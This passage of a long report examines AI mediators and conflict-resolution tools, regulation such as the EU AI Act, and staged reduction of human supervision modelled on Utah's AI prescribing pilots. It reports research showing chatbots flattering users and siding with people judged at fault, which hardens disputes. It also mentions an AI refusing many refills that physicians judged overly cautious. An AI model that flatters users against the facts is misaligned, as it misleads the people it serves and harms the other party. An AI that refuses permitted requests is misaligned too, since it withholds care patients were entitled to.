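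On a seven-point scale, the median score for better communication and less aggression was 5.71 with either guide, 5.29 with the reminder and 5.00 without AI. Only the guides did significantly better than no AI, which suggests that telling angry people to stop helps little without advice on what to say instead. Only the Empathetic Guide significantly improved self-reflection and understanding of the partner, with a median of 6.00 compared with 5.17 without AI. Seventy per cent of participants considered it the most effective version.

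The preference changed when the conflicts were real. Seven couples then used the app at home for four weeks, and could leave out any argument they felt was too private for the study. The group was too small to compare statistically, but in interviews several people said the long, warm messages were easy to ignore in a heated argument. The Neutral Guide was quicker to take in. A trainer who improves an AI's prompt through role-play could therefore end up with a version that people like in a workshop but ignore at home.

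All the scores were self-reported, so participants may have felt less aggressive without sending fewer hurtful messages. They were also mostly young and willing to work on their relationships. Still, most seem to have used the advice thoughtfully. They tended to rewrite a message in their own words instead of copying the suggestion, which should also leave their partner in less doubt about who wrote it.

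The sender has an advantage over any trainer because she knows what happened and how she feels. In the dispute about the leak, the mediator had to ask the tenant how long she had waited, a detail the tenant could have added herself. However, the sender is also angry and far from neutral about the dispute.

The user is in a particularly poor position to check what the AI tells her about her partner. One participant reported suddenly realising, after reading the analysis, that the other person "is also trying so hard" to prevent a fight. This may well have been true, but nobody had asked the other person, who could have confirmed it. Rosenberg phrases his guesses about other people's needs as questions to those people. A trainer could make the AI end its analysis with such a question for the user to ask her partner.

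The app also counts commands as verbal aggression, along with personal judgements, labels and accusations. "Don't come to the flat tonight" is a command, and sometimes a necessary one. If the couple agreed to share a sample of the messages the AI held back, a trainer could check how often it tried to soften a plain refusal.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known claim that AI can outperform human mediators comes from research on the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024. The system helped small groups find common ground on public questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Its models are now long out of date, but its method is still instructive.

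Each member first wrote an opinion. One language model used these opinions to write many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The software combined the predicted rankings as if the members had voted, and showed the group the winning statement. Members then wrote criticisms, the software produced revised statements, and the members chose between the first winner and the new one.

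Participants endorsed these statements more strongly than statements by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterward. The simulated election contributed more to this than the drafting did. The result held in a sample chosen to represent the British population. After the round of criticism, however, the system gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group, which some people would consider a good thing.

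Much of this would not carry over to an ordinary mediation. The members did not have to reach a binding agreement or deal with harm that one of them had done to another. They exchanged written opinions through the machine without talking to each other. An election is also little help when only two people vote. If separated parents prefer different custody plans, the vote is a tie, and someone still has to find out why each parent prefers theirs.

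The prediction step could also be unfair in a way that doesn't show in the final text. If the model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in a non-standard dialect, it casts their votes wrongly but may still produce a statement that sounds balanced. To detect this, a reviewer would need to compare the predicted rankings with the ones that members gave and see whether the errors were larger for some groups than for others.

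Someone building such a system today could use ordinary chatbots with suitable prompts for both roles, which makes it easier to run without the research team that once checked it.

### Independent use on campuses

Sway is already widely used without human facilitators. Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella developed the idea at Carnegie Mellon University. Sway pairs students who disagree about a topic their instructor chose, and an AI called Guide joins their text chat. Guide asks for reasons and evidence and tries to calm tense moments. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement*, it is meant to stop students from talking past each other. Sway also suggests more respectful wording for messages it classifies as unconstructive.

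More than 11,000 students at over 100 institutions have used Sway, according to Heterodox Academy's *Sway* (2026). *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin* (Jones, 2026) reports that Stone, an economist at Bowdoin College, uses it in his classes and has urged colleagues to try it. Without Sway, some students may stay silent on controversial topics. EdScoop's *Universities test AI as debate aid for controversial topics* cites a claim on Sway's website that most college students in the United States fear talking about Israel and Palestine on campus.

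The published results are encouraging. After one 30-minute conversation, the share of students with extreme positions fell by 23 per cent, and 56 per cent of those who began at either end of the scale finished with a more moderate view. But students who start at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards, and some people give a milder answer the second time regardless of the conversation. The figures also don't separate the effect of Guide from that of talking to a classmate, which a comparison with pairs who chatted without Guide would help to do. Moderation also isn't necessarily an improvement, since an extreme view can be right.

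The evidence on fairness is stronger. More than 600 politically diverse Americans read real transcripts and saw no bias towards either side. They did notice bias when the researchers introduced it on purpose, which makes their finding of no bias more believable. In a separate survey of over 3,500 students, 87 per cent agreed that Guide had treated both sides with equal respect and 3 per cent disagreed.

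That 3 per cent is still about a hundred students, and a trainer would want to read their conversations first, but Sway's privacy rules restrict access. Instructors can't read transcripts that identify students, and taking part in research is optional. Students may speak more freely as a result, and 92 per cent said they felt comfortable sharing honest opinions, but the people who know them best can't check what Guide said to them. Sway also reports that it flagged fewer than 0.4 per cent of over 250,000 messages as unconstructive, but this figure doesn't include any the software missed. A service could ask students who felt badly treated whether an outside reviewer might read their chat, without showing it to their instructor.

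Experience with Sway supports letting AI mediate unsupervised in low-stakes disagreements. A student can leave a bad conversation about gun control and doesn't have to sign an agreement, so less is at stake than for neighbours who share a drive.

### When each side has its own chatbot

Many people now take a conflict to an AI without the other person. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. In the full version of their study, published in *Science* in March 2026, they tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all these posters to be at fault, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

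The experiments show how this could make a mediator's job harder. Flattery made people surer of themselves and less willing to make up. It also made their letters to the other person less likely to contain an apology or an admission of fault: 50 per cent did after flattering answers, compared with 75 per cent after critical ones.

Neither changing an AI's tone nor labelling its replies as AI-written made a significant difference. Replies in a cool, mechanical style affected people's judgement about as much as warm ones. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. People still need an honest label to give consent, but it doesn't protect them from bad advice.

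Participants often described the flattering AI as objective or fair, and the effects were stronger among people who considered their adviser objective. This is awkward in mediation, where people expect the mediator to be neutral. If the AI praises each party in private, both may arrive at the joint session believing that a neutral third party agrees with them.

The experiments compared an AI that endorsed people's behaviour with one that disapproved of it, without a neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues measured what participants intended to do but didn't follow them to see whether they reconciled. Newer models may flatter less, though those Pulipaka and colleagues tested still did so often.

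Lawyers describe similar problems in real disputes. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports their complaints that clients' AI use creates unrealistic expectations, brings in wrong or irrelevant case law and makes clients doubt their own lawyers. Stenlund (2026), in *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that misleading chatbot advice in American divorce and custody cases makes more work for family lawyers and raises their clients' costs. In Britain, the Family Mediation Council has warned separating couples against relying on AI for decisions about divorce (Family Law, *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI*).

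Lawyers have a financial interest, and they are more likely to hear about a chatbot's bad advice than about a quarrel it resolved. These reports don't count either. A client may also be right to doubt her lawyer. But the unrealistic expectations are what one would predict from Cheng's experiments, and a party who believes she will win in court has little reason to compromise.

None of this directly tests an AI mediator that hears both sides, and it may even strengthen the access argument. If two people would otherwise each consult a chatbot that agrees with them, an unsupervised AI that has to write one message for both could be an improvement. In a shared chat, both would see it if the AI told each of them that the other was entirely to blame. No published trial seems to have compared these two arrangements, although one would be fairly easy to run.

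Supervising the mediator's own AI doesn't address advice that a party got from another chatbot beforehand. In pre-mediation, a trainer or mediator can ask what the party told the chatbot and what answer they got. If the party is willing, they can then describe the dispute to the same chatbot as the other side would, leaving out anything confidential. If its answer supports that version too, the party can see that the first answer was worth little.

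## Which conflicts need a human, and what the rules require

An AI that can safely referee a student debate may still be a bad choice for two parents deciding how to split time with their children. An AI's skill with words doesn't settle the questions people usually ask when deciding which conflicts need a human: how much harm a mistake would do, whether it could be undone, how equal the parties are, whether they could notice and refuse a bad suggestion, whether they agreed to use an AI, and who is accountable for the outcome.

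### The criteria

Whether a conflict needs a human depends first on how severe a mistake would be and how easily people could undo it. Flatmates can change a cleaning rota whenever they like, so they need little protection from a bad one. A divorce settlement is hard to reopen after both sides have signed it, but there is usually a gap before they sign. Eleven of the 21 mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed draft agreements that the parties can take to a court to make binding. One of Ivy's cases reopened after a year because a spouse had not yet gone through the agreement with a lawyer and wouldn't sign it. An online service with an "accept" button would remove that gap, which acts as a safeguard.

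When power is unequal, both sides can accept an agreement that is still unfair. Stephen, another of the mediators, had a case in which the husband wanted his wife "on the street". Stephen worked on the husband until the terms were fair. An AI instructed only to help people agree might have written up the husband's terms. Garcia Ayala and colleagues add that an AI priced per agreement may favour quick settlements, and so whichever party can decide fastest. The husband could reasonably have complained, though, that Stephen took sides.

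A party can reject a bad suggestion only if she can tell it is bad. The tenant with the leak could see that GPT-4 had dropped her complaint, because she had written it. A wife who hears that half the house is a fair exchange for her husband's pension may not know whether that is true.

Consent requires knowing that an AI is involved and being able to say no. In *AI and Community Mediation*, Stephens (2025) collected the views of six leaders of community mediation programmes in North Carolina and Maryland, who averaged more than twenty years' experience. One, Frances Henderson, thought parties would certainly have to opt in before an AI proposed ways to settle. She also wondered whether people would feel as committed to an option from an AI's list as to one they had worked out themselves. Consent is weaker when the only alternative is a four-month wait for a human mediator, though a party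 might still sensibly choose the AI.

Finally, somebody has to explain a bad outcome and try to put it right. A supervisor who approved forty messages in a hurry can't do much of either. The organisation that chose the AI is better placed to do both, provided the parties can reach a named person there with the power to reopen the case.

### Four conflicts

| | Practice exercise | Flatmates' quarrel | Divorce with children | Suspected violence |
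|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely harm | A bad habit | Someone moves out | Years under an unfair arrangement | Injury or death |
| Can people undo it? | Easily | Usually | With difficulty | Often not |
| Power | No real opponent | Roughly equal, unless one holds the lease | Often unequal in money or information | Unequal |
| Can a party notice and refuse a bad suggestion? | Yes, with some teaching | Mostly | Partly, but the children can't | Perhaps not safely |
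| Consent | Simple | Simple if all can refuse | Requires knowing one's rights | May be coerced |
| Who answers | The trainer | The service | The mediator and her organisation | A professional trained in screening for violence |
| Suitable supervision | Later review of a sample | Independent use, with a human on call | A human mediator who approves anything about terms | A human from the first contact |

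What comes up in the conversation matters more than the labels at the top. A learner who rehearses with an invented neighbour risks very little. If she rehearses with a simulation of her own husband and takes the AI's advice home, she is preparing for a real dispute, so somebody should read that advice sooner.

European regulators make a similar distinction in emergency services. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a chatbot that judges how urgently someone needs crisis mental health care is high-risk, but a simulator that first responders use to practise dealing with floods and wildfires is not.

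A single sentence can turn a quarrel between flatmates into a conflict that needs a human, as happened when Nora mentioned Tom's brother. An AI working alone should therefore hand over to a human whenever a party mentions fear, threats or being unable to leave. Some handovers will be unnecessary, and two people arguing about dishes will have to wait for a phone call, but that delay is a minor drawback.

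The people with the most to lose in a divorce may be absent from the mediation. A six-year-old can't object that the proposed schedule has her changing homes four times a week. Her parents may both accept it because they are tired, so their agreement is weak evidence that the schedule is good. A human mediator should approve every proposal about the children, the house or money, and each parent should see a lawyer before signing. An AI can still do plenty, including arithmetic, which a mediator can check. Henderson told Stephens that she could have used one that week in a divorce with complicated calculations.

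### When a victim chooses mediation

Ana, a divorce mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, sometimes takes cases of suspected violence, although the obvious rule is to refuse them. She may take a case if the client has clearly decided to mediate and she thinks mediation can be safe. Some of her clients know that a court might give them more, but a court case would be long and bitter, and they would stay married to a violent partner until it ended. Ana describes their reasoning as "It's worth it to me to get the hell out of here." Three other interviewees, Leo, Ethan and Sophie, also accept cases of domestic violence or sexual harassment when they believe mediation could help the victim.

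The study's hypothetical screening agent would judge risk from private interviews, intake forms, case histories and legal records, and, where possible, from tone of voice, facial expressions and hesitation. In Ana's cases, it would correctly recognise the danger but then block the way out the victim had chosen.

The opposite error, missing a real victim, is at least as worrying. Garcia Ayala and colleagues cite a 2009 review in which some screening tools for partner violence had a sensitivity as low as 30 per cent, meaning they would miss 70 of every 100 victims. That was the lowest figure in the range, and the review predates today's AI. The researchers simply assumed that their agent would do better.

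Suppose 1,000 couples come to a service and 100 of them have a history of violence. A tool with 30 per cent sensitivity flags 30 of those 100. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900 couples, which is 45, then 925 couples get a clear result. Of these, 70 have a history of violence, or 7.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all couples. The mediator therefore learns very little from a clear result, though she could easily become less watchful because of it.

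With 90 per cent sensitivity, only 1.2 per cent of the couples with a clear result would have such a history, but the tool would flag 135 couples instead of 75. If a flag automatically ends the mediation, a more sensitive tool also excludes more people like Ana's clients. Greater accuracy alone can't solve this, because the rule would override the victim's choice even when the tool correctly detected violence.

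The solution is to separate detecting danger from deciding what to do about it. A flag should lead to a private conversation with someone trained in domestic violence, who can discuss legal advice, separate rooms and a safe way home. That person also has to find out whether the client personally wants a quick settlement. A frightened wife might say exactly what Ana's clients say because her husband has told her to.

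A flag could also help mediators whose employers assign them cases they think are unsuitable, because they could point to an independent assessment when they ask to decline.

Human mediators also miss abuse. Ivy once ran a 30-minute session that seemed to go well. Afterwards, the husband wrote to say that his wife was verbally abusive and they could not do this together. Ivy said she wouldn't have noticed otherwise. Garcia Ayala and colleagues doubt that people would trust an AI with such a disclosure. Some people might find it easier to type it to a machine than to say it to a stranger, so it seems best to offer both an AI and a human mediator.

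### Whether an AI can be present

Some people would want a human involved even if the AI never made a mistake. Seid, a certified NVC trainer, writes that "AI cannot offer presence", meaning it cannot attend fully to what another person is going through. He says a language model can simulate empathy, sometimes eerily well, but has no experience behind the words. He worries that people will settle for simulated empathy instead of real connection.

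The argument depends on people in conflict needing this kind of presence from whoever helps them. But many may care more about getting their money back, keeping the matter private, or having a listener who is still patient on the fifth telling. Tracee Ford, one of the community mediation leaders in Stephens, belongs to several marginalised groups and is used to other people being in charge. "Maybe AI will be more compassionate than humans to humans," she said. Her colleague Will Dudenhausen had often thought face-to-face work irreplaceable until the pandemic moved him to video calls, which went much better than he expected. He still saw AI as a big step towards losing the human element.

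Other people come to mediation to be heard by someone, and a better settlement would not help them. Mike, a mediator in the study by Garcia Ayala and colleagues, sees coworkers who just want to get something off their chests. They agree to disagree and go back to work with nothing in writing.

Seid's own distinction between needs and strategies offers a partial answer. He counts presence among human needs, so a human mediator is only one strategy for meeting it, and the two parties may be able to meet it for each other. If an AI gets two brothers to put down their phones and talk, it has arguably done more for presence than a mediator who does most of the talking. Seid himself thinks AI might help people practise being present, and he imagines a coach who lets it write her session notes so she can give clients her full attention.

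The presence argument is separate from the safety argument. A more accurate AI would make fewer serious errors, but it would not answer Seid's objection, which is to what an AI is. Presence doesn't guarantee safety either, since Ivy was there for the whole half hour and missed the abuse.

Adults can choose to go without a human listener, and a service should let them, as long as they understand the choice and can change their minds. But they can't waive a child's safety, and a frightened partner may not be free to waive her own. The service has to limit the choice where safety is at risk, whatever the parties say they prefer.

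### When no human can be reached

Sometimes the choice is between an AI and nobody. In *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case, though it did not involve mediation. They surveyed 89 volunteers and interviewed 15 from Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, groups that provide food, medical help and shelter during the war. Nine of the 15 interviewees used generative AI in this work.

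One volunteer said that if a girl has a seizure, there is no doctor nearby, and the journey to one could get her killed, "you have to turn to" AI. Another volunteer was inspecting a solar power system at a dialysis centre. He was alone, had no measuring tape and doubted that he could return, so he asked Google's Gemini whether shadows would fall on the panels. He later asked the engineer responsible about the shadows, and the engineer had already allowed for them.

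Ali and colleagues conclude that war made AI most useful where its output was hardest to check. In the survey, 65.2 per cent of volunteers agreed that AI could be useful in their fast-paced work, but only 41.6 per cent agreed that its information was usually accurate. The researchers accept that AI can help provisionally when nobody else is available, but say its unverified output should not be the only basis for a consequential decision.

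The study doesn't show that the AI's advice was good. Nearly all the interviewees declined to share their screens for security reasons, so the researchers had to rely on what people told them. They also recruited through existing contacts, and most participants needed a device, a connection and some safety, so volunteers in the worst conditions were probably underrepresented.

In mediation, the argument from absence is strong for urgent and temporary matters, but most quarrels, unlike a seizure, can wait. If two separated parents are arguing by text at eleven at night, an AI could help them settle who collects their son in the morning and suggest that they leave the rest for later. It should not help them agree on a permanent schedule at that hour just because no mediator is available. A temporary arrangement should also have an end date, because the parents may otherwise start treating it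 as permanent.

An AI mediator can also be dangerous to use because it is not physically present. One volunteer left his phone at a hospital or hid it, because armed men might search it and take his messages as evidence that he supported the other side. An abusive partner may search a phone too. A victim who types her fears into a mediation app could be in danger before the AI answers, so the service should first ask whether anyone else can read what is on her device.

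The volunteers still held people responsible for what they did with AI. One who used it for financial reports said that anyone who passed on unchecked output was answerable for it: "We cannot leave it at 'It was the AI's fault.'" That standard is reasonable for a volunteer preparing accounts, but it would be harsh on a party in a dispute, who came for help because she couldn't judge the matter herself.

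### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III lists as high-risk AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. It also lists AI intended for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution" (SpringLex, 2024), which includes mediation and arbitration.

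*Recital 61*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, narrows this to systems for dispute resolution bodies, and only where the outcome has legal effects for the parties. *Clashing Frameworks* (2025), an article on the Act and arbitration, also treats legal effects as part of the test. The wording fits arbitration better than mediation because an arbitrator applies the law and imposes a result, while a mediator may never mention the law.

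A mediation centre's AI that tells a divorcing couple how a court would probably divide their house is very likely high-risk. Sophie's "second voice" would do much the same thing by giving parties their odds in court, but it is less clear whether a mediator working alone counts as a dispute resolution body. A certified trainer who uses AI to teach NVC is probably outside point 8(a). So are a couple's messaging app and a general chatbot that one party consults privately, because the test is what the system is intended for.

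The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists Commission examples under this point, but they all concern courts. The table applies them to mediation by analogy.

| What the AI does in a mediation | Closest example from the courts | Probable position |
|---|---|---|
| Sends documents and handles fees | Routine administrative work | Not high-risk |
| Transcribes the session | Transcribing a hearing | Not high-risk |
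| Picks out each side's key arguments | Selecting arguments from a transcript for a judge | Possibly high-risk |
| Polishes the final agreement | Improving a judgment's style without changing its content | Exempt |
| Estimates who would win in court | Suggesting how the law applies to the facts | High-risk |

A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting one product into harmless parts. In the Commission's example of a tool for repetitive court cases, the parts count together if their joint output could influence the decision. The exemptions are narrow. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, they cover AI that performs narrow procedural tasks, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a human assessment.

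Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Article 14 requires human oversight of every system in that class. A service whose AI predicts court outcomes therefore can't avoid the rules by having a trainer approve each prediction.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, ignore its output and stop it. A human doesn't have to approve every message. Depending on the case, approval before sending or live monitoring might be enough. Reviewing sessions only after they end probably wouldn't be, because by then nobody can stop them.

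These requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027, because an amending law adopted in 2026 postponed them for this group of high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that the European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk class on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June. The Commission does not consider the examples in the guidelines exhaustive, so it could still add one about mediation.

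The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026 and was not part of the delay, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). It applies whether or not a system is high-risk. A service in the EU that copied Bergen and Kraus's prompt, which has the AI disclose that it is an AI only if someone asks, would probably break this rule.

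### Therapy laws and professional guidance

Some American states have been stricter about therapy. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's written consent, to help with recorded sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. In the same year, Utah chose instead to require mental health chatbots to tell users that they are not human.

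An Illinois-style rule for mediation would let an AI draft proposals for a mediator to approve. It would forbid the AI from working independently, including interviewing parties alone, which Bergen and Kraus's system does. It would also ban screening agents that read faces and voices.

The comparison has limits. Illinois could reserve therapy for licensed people because a licence already existed, whereas most states don't license mediators and NVC certification is private. A ban would also apply equally to disputes over parcels, parking and custody, although those over parcels and parking carry little of the risk that justifies it. Utah's labelling rule suits minor disputes better, but it doesn't help someone who is too frightened to refuse.

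Mediation bodies have so far mostly issued advice. The International Bar Association's mediation committee drafted guidelines on the uses, risks and safeguards of generative AI in 2025, but Garcia Ayala and colleagues note that nobody has yet enforced them. Family Law reported the Family Mediation Council's warning to separating couples. That warning is a good reason to keep a human in divorce cases, but it doesn't settle how a mediator should use AI in her own work.

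The six community mediation leaders in Stephens come closer to addressing that question. They answered a short survey, studied an article and several videos about AI in mediation, then completed a second survey and joined a one-hour focus group. They worried most that AI would reinforce power inequalities and weaken the parties' self-determination. Laura Jeffords, who had used AI more than the others, objected to the promise of "objective information". In her kind of mediation, the mediator is an expert on the process and should not bring in data that may conflict with the parties' values. She suspected that such information would mostly reflect the dominant culture and disadvantage poorer and less educated people.

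In one video, a divorce mediator consulted ChatGPT about her own work, and Jeffords thought she was using it to validate herself. AI can evidently flatter a supervisor as easily as a party. If a trainer asks the AI whether she handled a session fairly, its approval is no more reliable than its approval of Nora's position on quiet hours.

Stephens recruited the six panelists through people he knew, and their views date from March 2024, when most of them had barely used AI. The panelists did see a place for it in intake, training, coaching and office work, which is close to where Kato wanted to begin. Even office work needs some checking. Grammarly once tried to change "small claims" to "tiny claims" in one of Jeffords's documents.

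## Reducing supervision in stages

Kato expected AI to mediate alone one day, but he gave no test for when trainers could stop supervising it. A service that follows his plan has to decide in advance what evidence would justify reducing supervision and what would require restoring it. Utah's regulators faced the same decision about AI that prescribes medicine and have published their rules.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

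In autumn 2026, Utah let an AI from Nolla Health start prescribing acne creams and gels to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

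Two other pilots let AI renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Doctronic's pilot covers about 190 common drugs, and its stages appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Legion Health's pilot covers psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and the office has published how often physicians must agree with the AI before it can advance to the next stage.

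| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla (acne treatments) | 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | Weekly sample |
| Doctronic (common refills) | 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10% each month |
| Legion (psychiatric refills) | 250 requests, over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Random sample each month |

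All three end in sampling, which is still review after the fact. Letting AI mediators work independently would go further than Utah has planned to go, even for acne cream.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains when physician supervision is reduced or restored in a pilot that starts new treatments. To leave the first stage, the AI and the physicians must agree in at least 95 per cent of cases. The AI must also have caught every "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the prescription or hand the patient to a human. A pilot that misses a benchmark doesn't advance. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, pause the AI's autonomous work and have physicians review every case again.

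An agreement rate is a weak test by itself, as Doctronic's first five months show. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician wanted more information first, a second physician reviewed the case, and counting approval by either one raised the rate to 97 per cent. Because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, the extra review could only raise the rate. A fairer check would also give the second physician a random sample of the renewals the first approved.

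State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the regulators' slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, some of the disagreement is ordinary difference of opinion, and a pass mark of 98 per cent may require more agreement from an AI than doctors reach among themselves. Doctronic also graded its disagreements by risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, lists the worst grade as "minor-to-moderate". Grading by harm would suit mediation better than an agreement rate, since two good mediators will often write quite different messages.

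### Why mediation is harder to test

Nolla's AI picks from a list of approved treatments, so a physician can check its choice against a guideline. An AI mediator can write anything, and a message that helps one party may harm the other. Pharmacists can also send any of the AI's refills back to a physician. The closest equivalent in mediation is a lawyer who reads the agreement before a party signs it, but many small disputes never involve a lawyer.

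A service could make its AI more like Nolla's by sorting messages by type. Reminders and simple open questions could move through the stages quickly and rewordings more slowly, while proposals about money or children might never leave the first stage.

The American Arbitration Association already uses an AI arbitrator that drafts a recommended award, which a human arbitrator trained by the association then reviews, according to the association's 2025 fact sheet. The association limits the tool to two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The parties have to choose it, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* explains.

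This is much easier to supervise than mediation. The reviewer has the same documents as the AI, nobody is waiting for her to reply, and any mistake will be in a single award that she can read in full. An AI mediator's mistakes may be spread over forty messages, and what the mediator needs to know may not be in writing.

The AI arbitrator also had little record to judge, and a stage produces evidence only if people use the service. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), it had not issued an award by March 2026, although the law firm expected it to take on other kinds of case later that year. The fact sheet advertises cost savings of at least 35 per cent, but it dates from a month before the launch, so the figure can't come from cases the AI arbitrator had handled for paying parties.

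The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth, gave the AI more freedom by letting it write to participants directly while clinicians monitored the conversations and could step in. The researchers also randomly assigned some people to a waiting list, which let them test whether the chatbot helped. A mediation service could test a reduction in supervision in a similar way, by randomly assigning half of its new cases to the next stage and keeping the other half at the current one. But a facilitator who contacts one party has to consider how it will look to the other, a concern Therabot's clinicians didn't have.

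### Four stages for a mediation service

The table gives one possible version, for a service that handles quarrels between flatmates or neighbours. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the human does | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the AI back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | Accepts or edits every message | 300 sessions with no serious error in any draft | A serious error restarts the count |
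| Live monitoring | Watches every session and can interrupt | 300 more without a serious error, and prompt handovers in tests | Any serious error |
| Later review of all sessions | Reads each transcript within a day | 1,000 more without a serious error, and follow-up with both parties | Any serious error or missed handover |
| Later review of a sample | Reads a random 10% and every flagged session | None: the AI stays here | Any serious error, a rise in complaints, or a major change to the AI |

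In the first stage, the service has to count errors in the AI's drafts as well as in the messages that the parties receive. Otherwise, an AI that repeatedly includes confidential information in its drafts will have a perfect record if the mediator always removes it.

Utah has no real equivalent of live monitoring, since a prescription gives a physician little to watch. In mediation, a mediator watching live can see whether the AI interrupts too much or fails to notice when someone stops replying. The service can also track progress easily by counting how often the mediator had to step in.

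Some serious errors don't show in any transcript. For example, a flatmate may accept a chore rota because another flatmate threatened him outside the session. The service should contact both parties separately after a few months to ask whether they kept the agreement and whether either felt pressured to accept it. A session shouldn't count as free of serious errors until this follow-up is done.

Reviewing a random sample of sessions detects serious errors slowly. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 sessions a week and makes a serious error in five of them. A reviewer who reads 10 per cent of the sessions and catches 70 per cent of the serious errors in them will notice one about every three weeks. By then, around 14 sessions will have gone wrong. Complaints and automatic flags must therefore be able to trigger a return to an earlier stage of supervision before the sample reveals an error.

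### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the AI gets through n independent sessions without a serious error. If its true error rate is p per session, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that would make this chance just 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

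After 300 clean sessions, the limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent. The true rate might be zero, but the record supports only the conclusion that it is below about 1 per cent.

That assumes reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch 70 per cent, the 1 per cent limit from the clean record covers only the errors they would notice, so the limit on all serious errors is 1 per cent divided by 0.7, or about 1.4 per cent. If they catch a third, as the doctors did with planted errors, the limit is 3 per cent.

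| Sessions without a noticed serious error | Limit if reviewers catch everything | Limit if reviewers catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.3% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.43% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% |

A hundred patients is therefore little evidence for letting an AI issue anything alone, though the decision is easier to defend when the AI is issuing acne cream and a physician reads the results the same day.

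The record is much weaker evidence about rare dangers. If 15 of the 300 sessions involve someone who is afraid, and the AI hands all 15 over to a human, it could still miss up to 18 per cent of such cases in the long run, because the relevant sample is only 15 sessions. (The 3/n estimate, 20 per cent, is slightly too high for a sample this small.) Utah's rule about hard stops has the same weakness if few of the first patients have a hard stop. A service can add practice sessions in which actors play frightened parties, but actors may be easier to recognise than people who are trying to hide their fear.

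Sessions also have to be independent. Thirty families who attend ten sessions each provide much less evidence than 300 families who attend one. Doctronic's original agreement counted patients, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now describes the threshold in prescriptions, and 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many users return almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

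A service could also pass by repeating the test until it succeeds. An AI with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing a block of 300 sessions without an error, but about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten blocks. Restarting makes sense after a genuine repair, but the service should record what it repaired and publish the failed attempts along with the successful one.

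### When the AI or the disputes change

The calculation assumes that the AI stays the same and that future disputes resemble past ones. A new model version may be better on average but worse at something that matters, just as one prompt made a model less sycophantic but worse at acknowledging feelings. The old version's 300 sessions are a reason for optimism about the new version, but they don't support the 1 per cent limit for it.

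Even an improvement to an AI system can weaken the evidence that it is safe. Physicians judged 31 per cent of the refusals by Doctronic's AI overly cautious, and its other co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients who were refused unnecessarily. But the early safety record comes from the cautious version, and a version that approves more renewals will also have more chances to approve a bad one.

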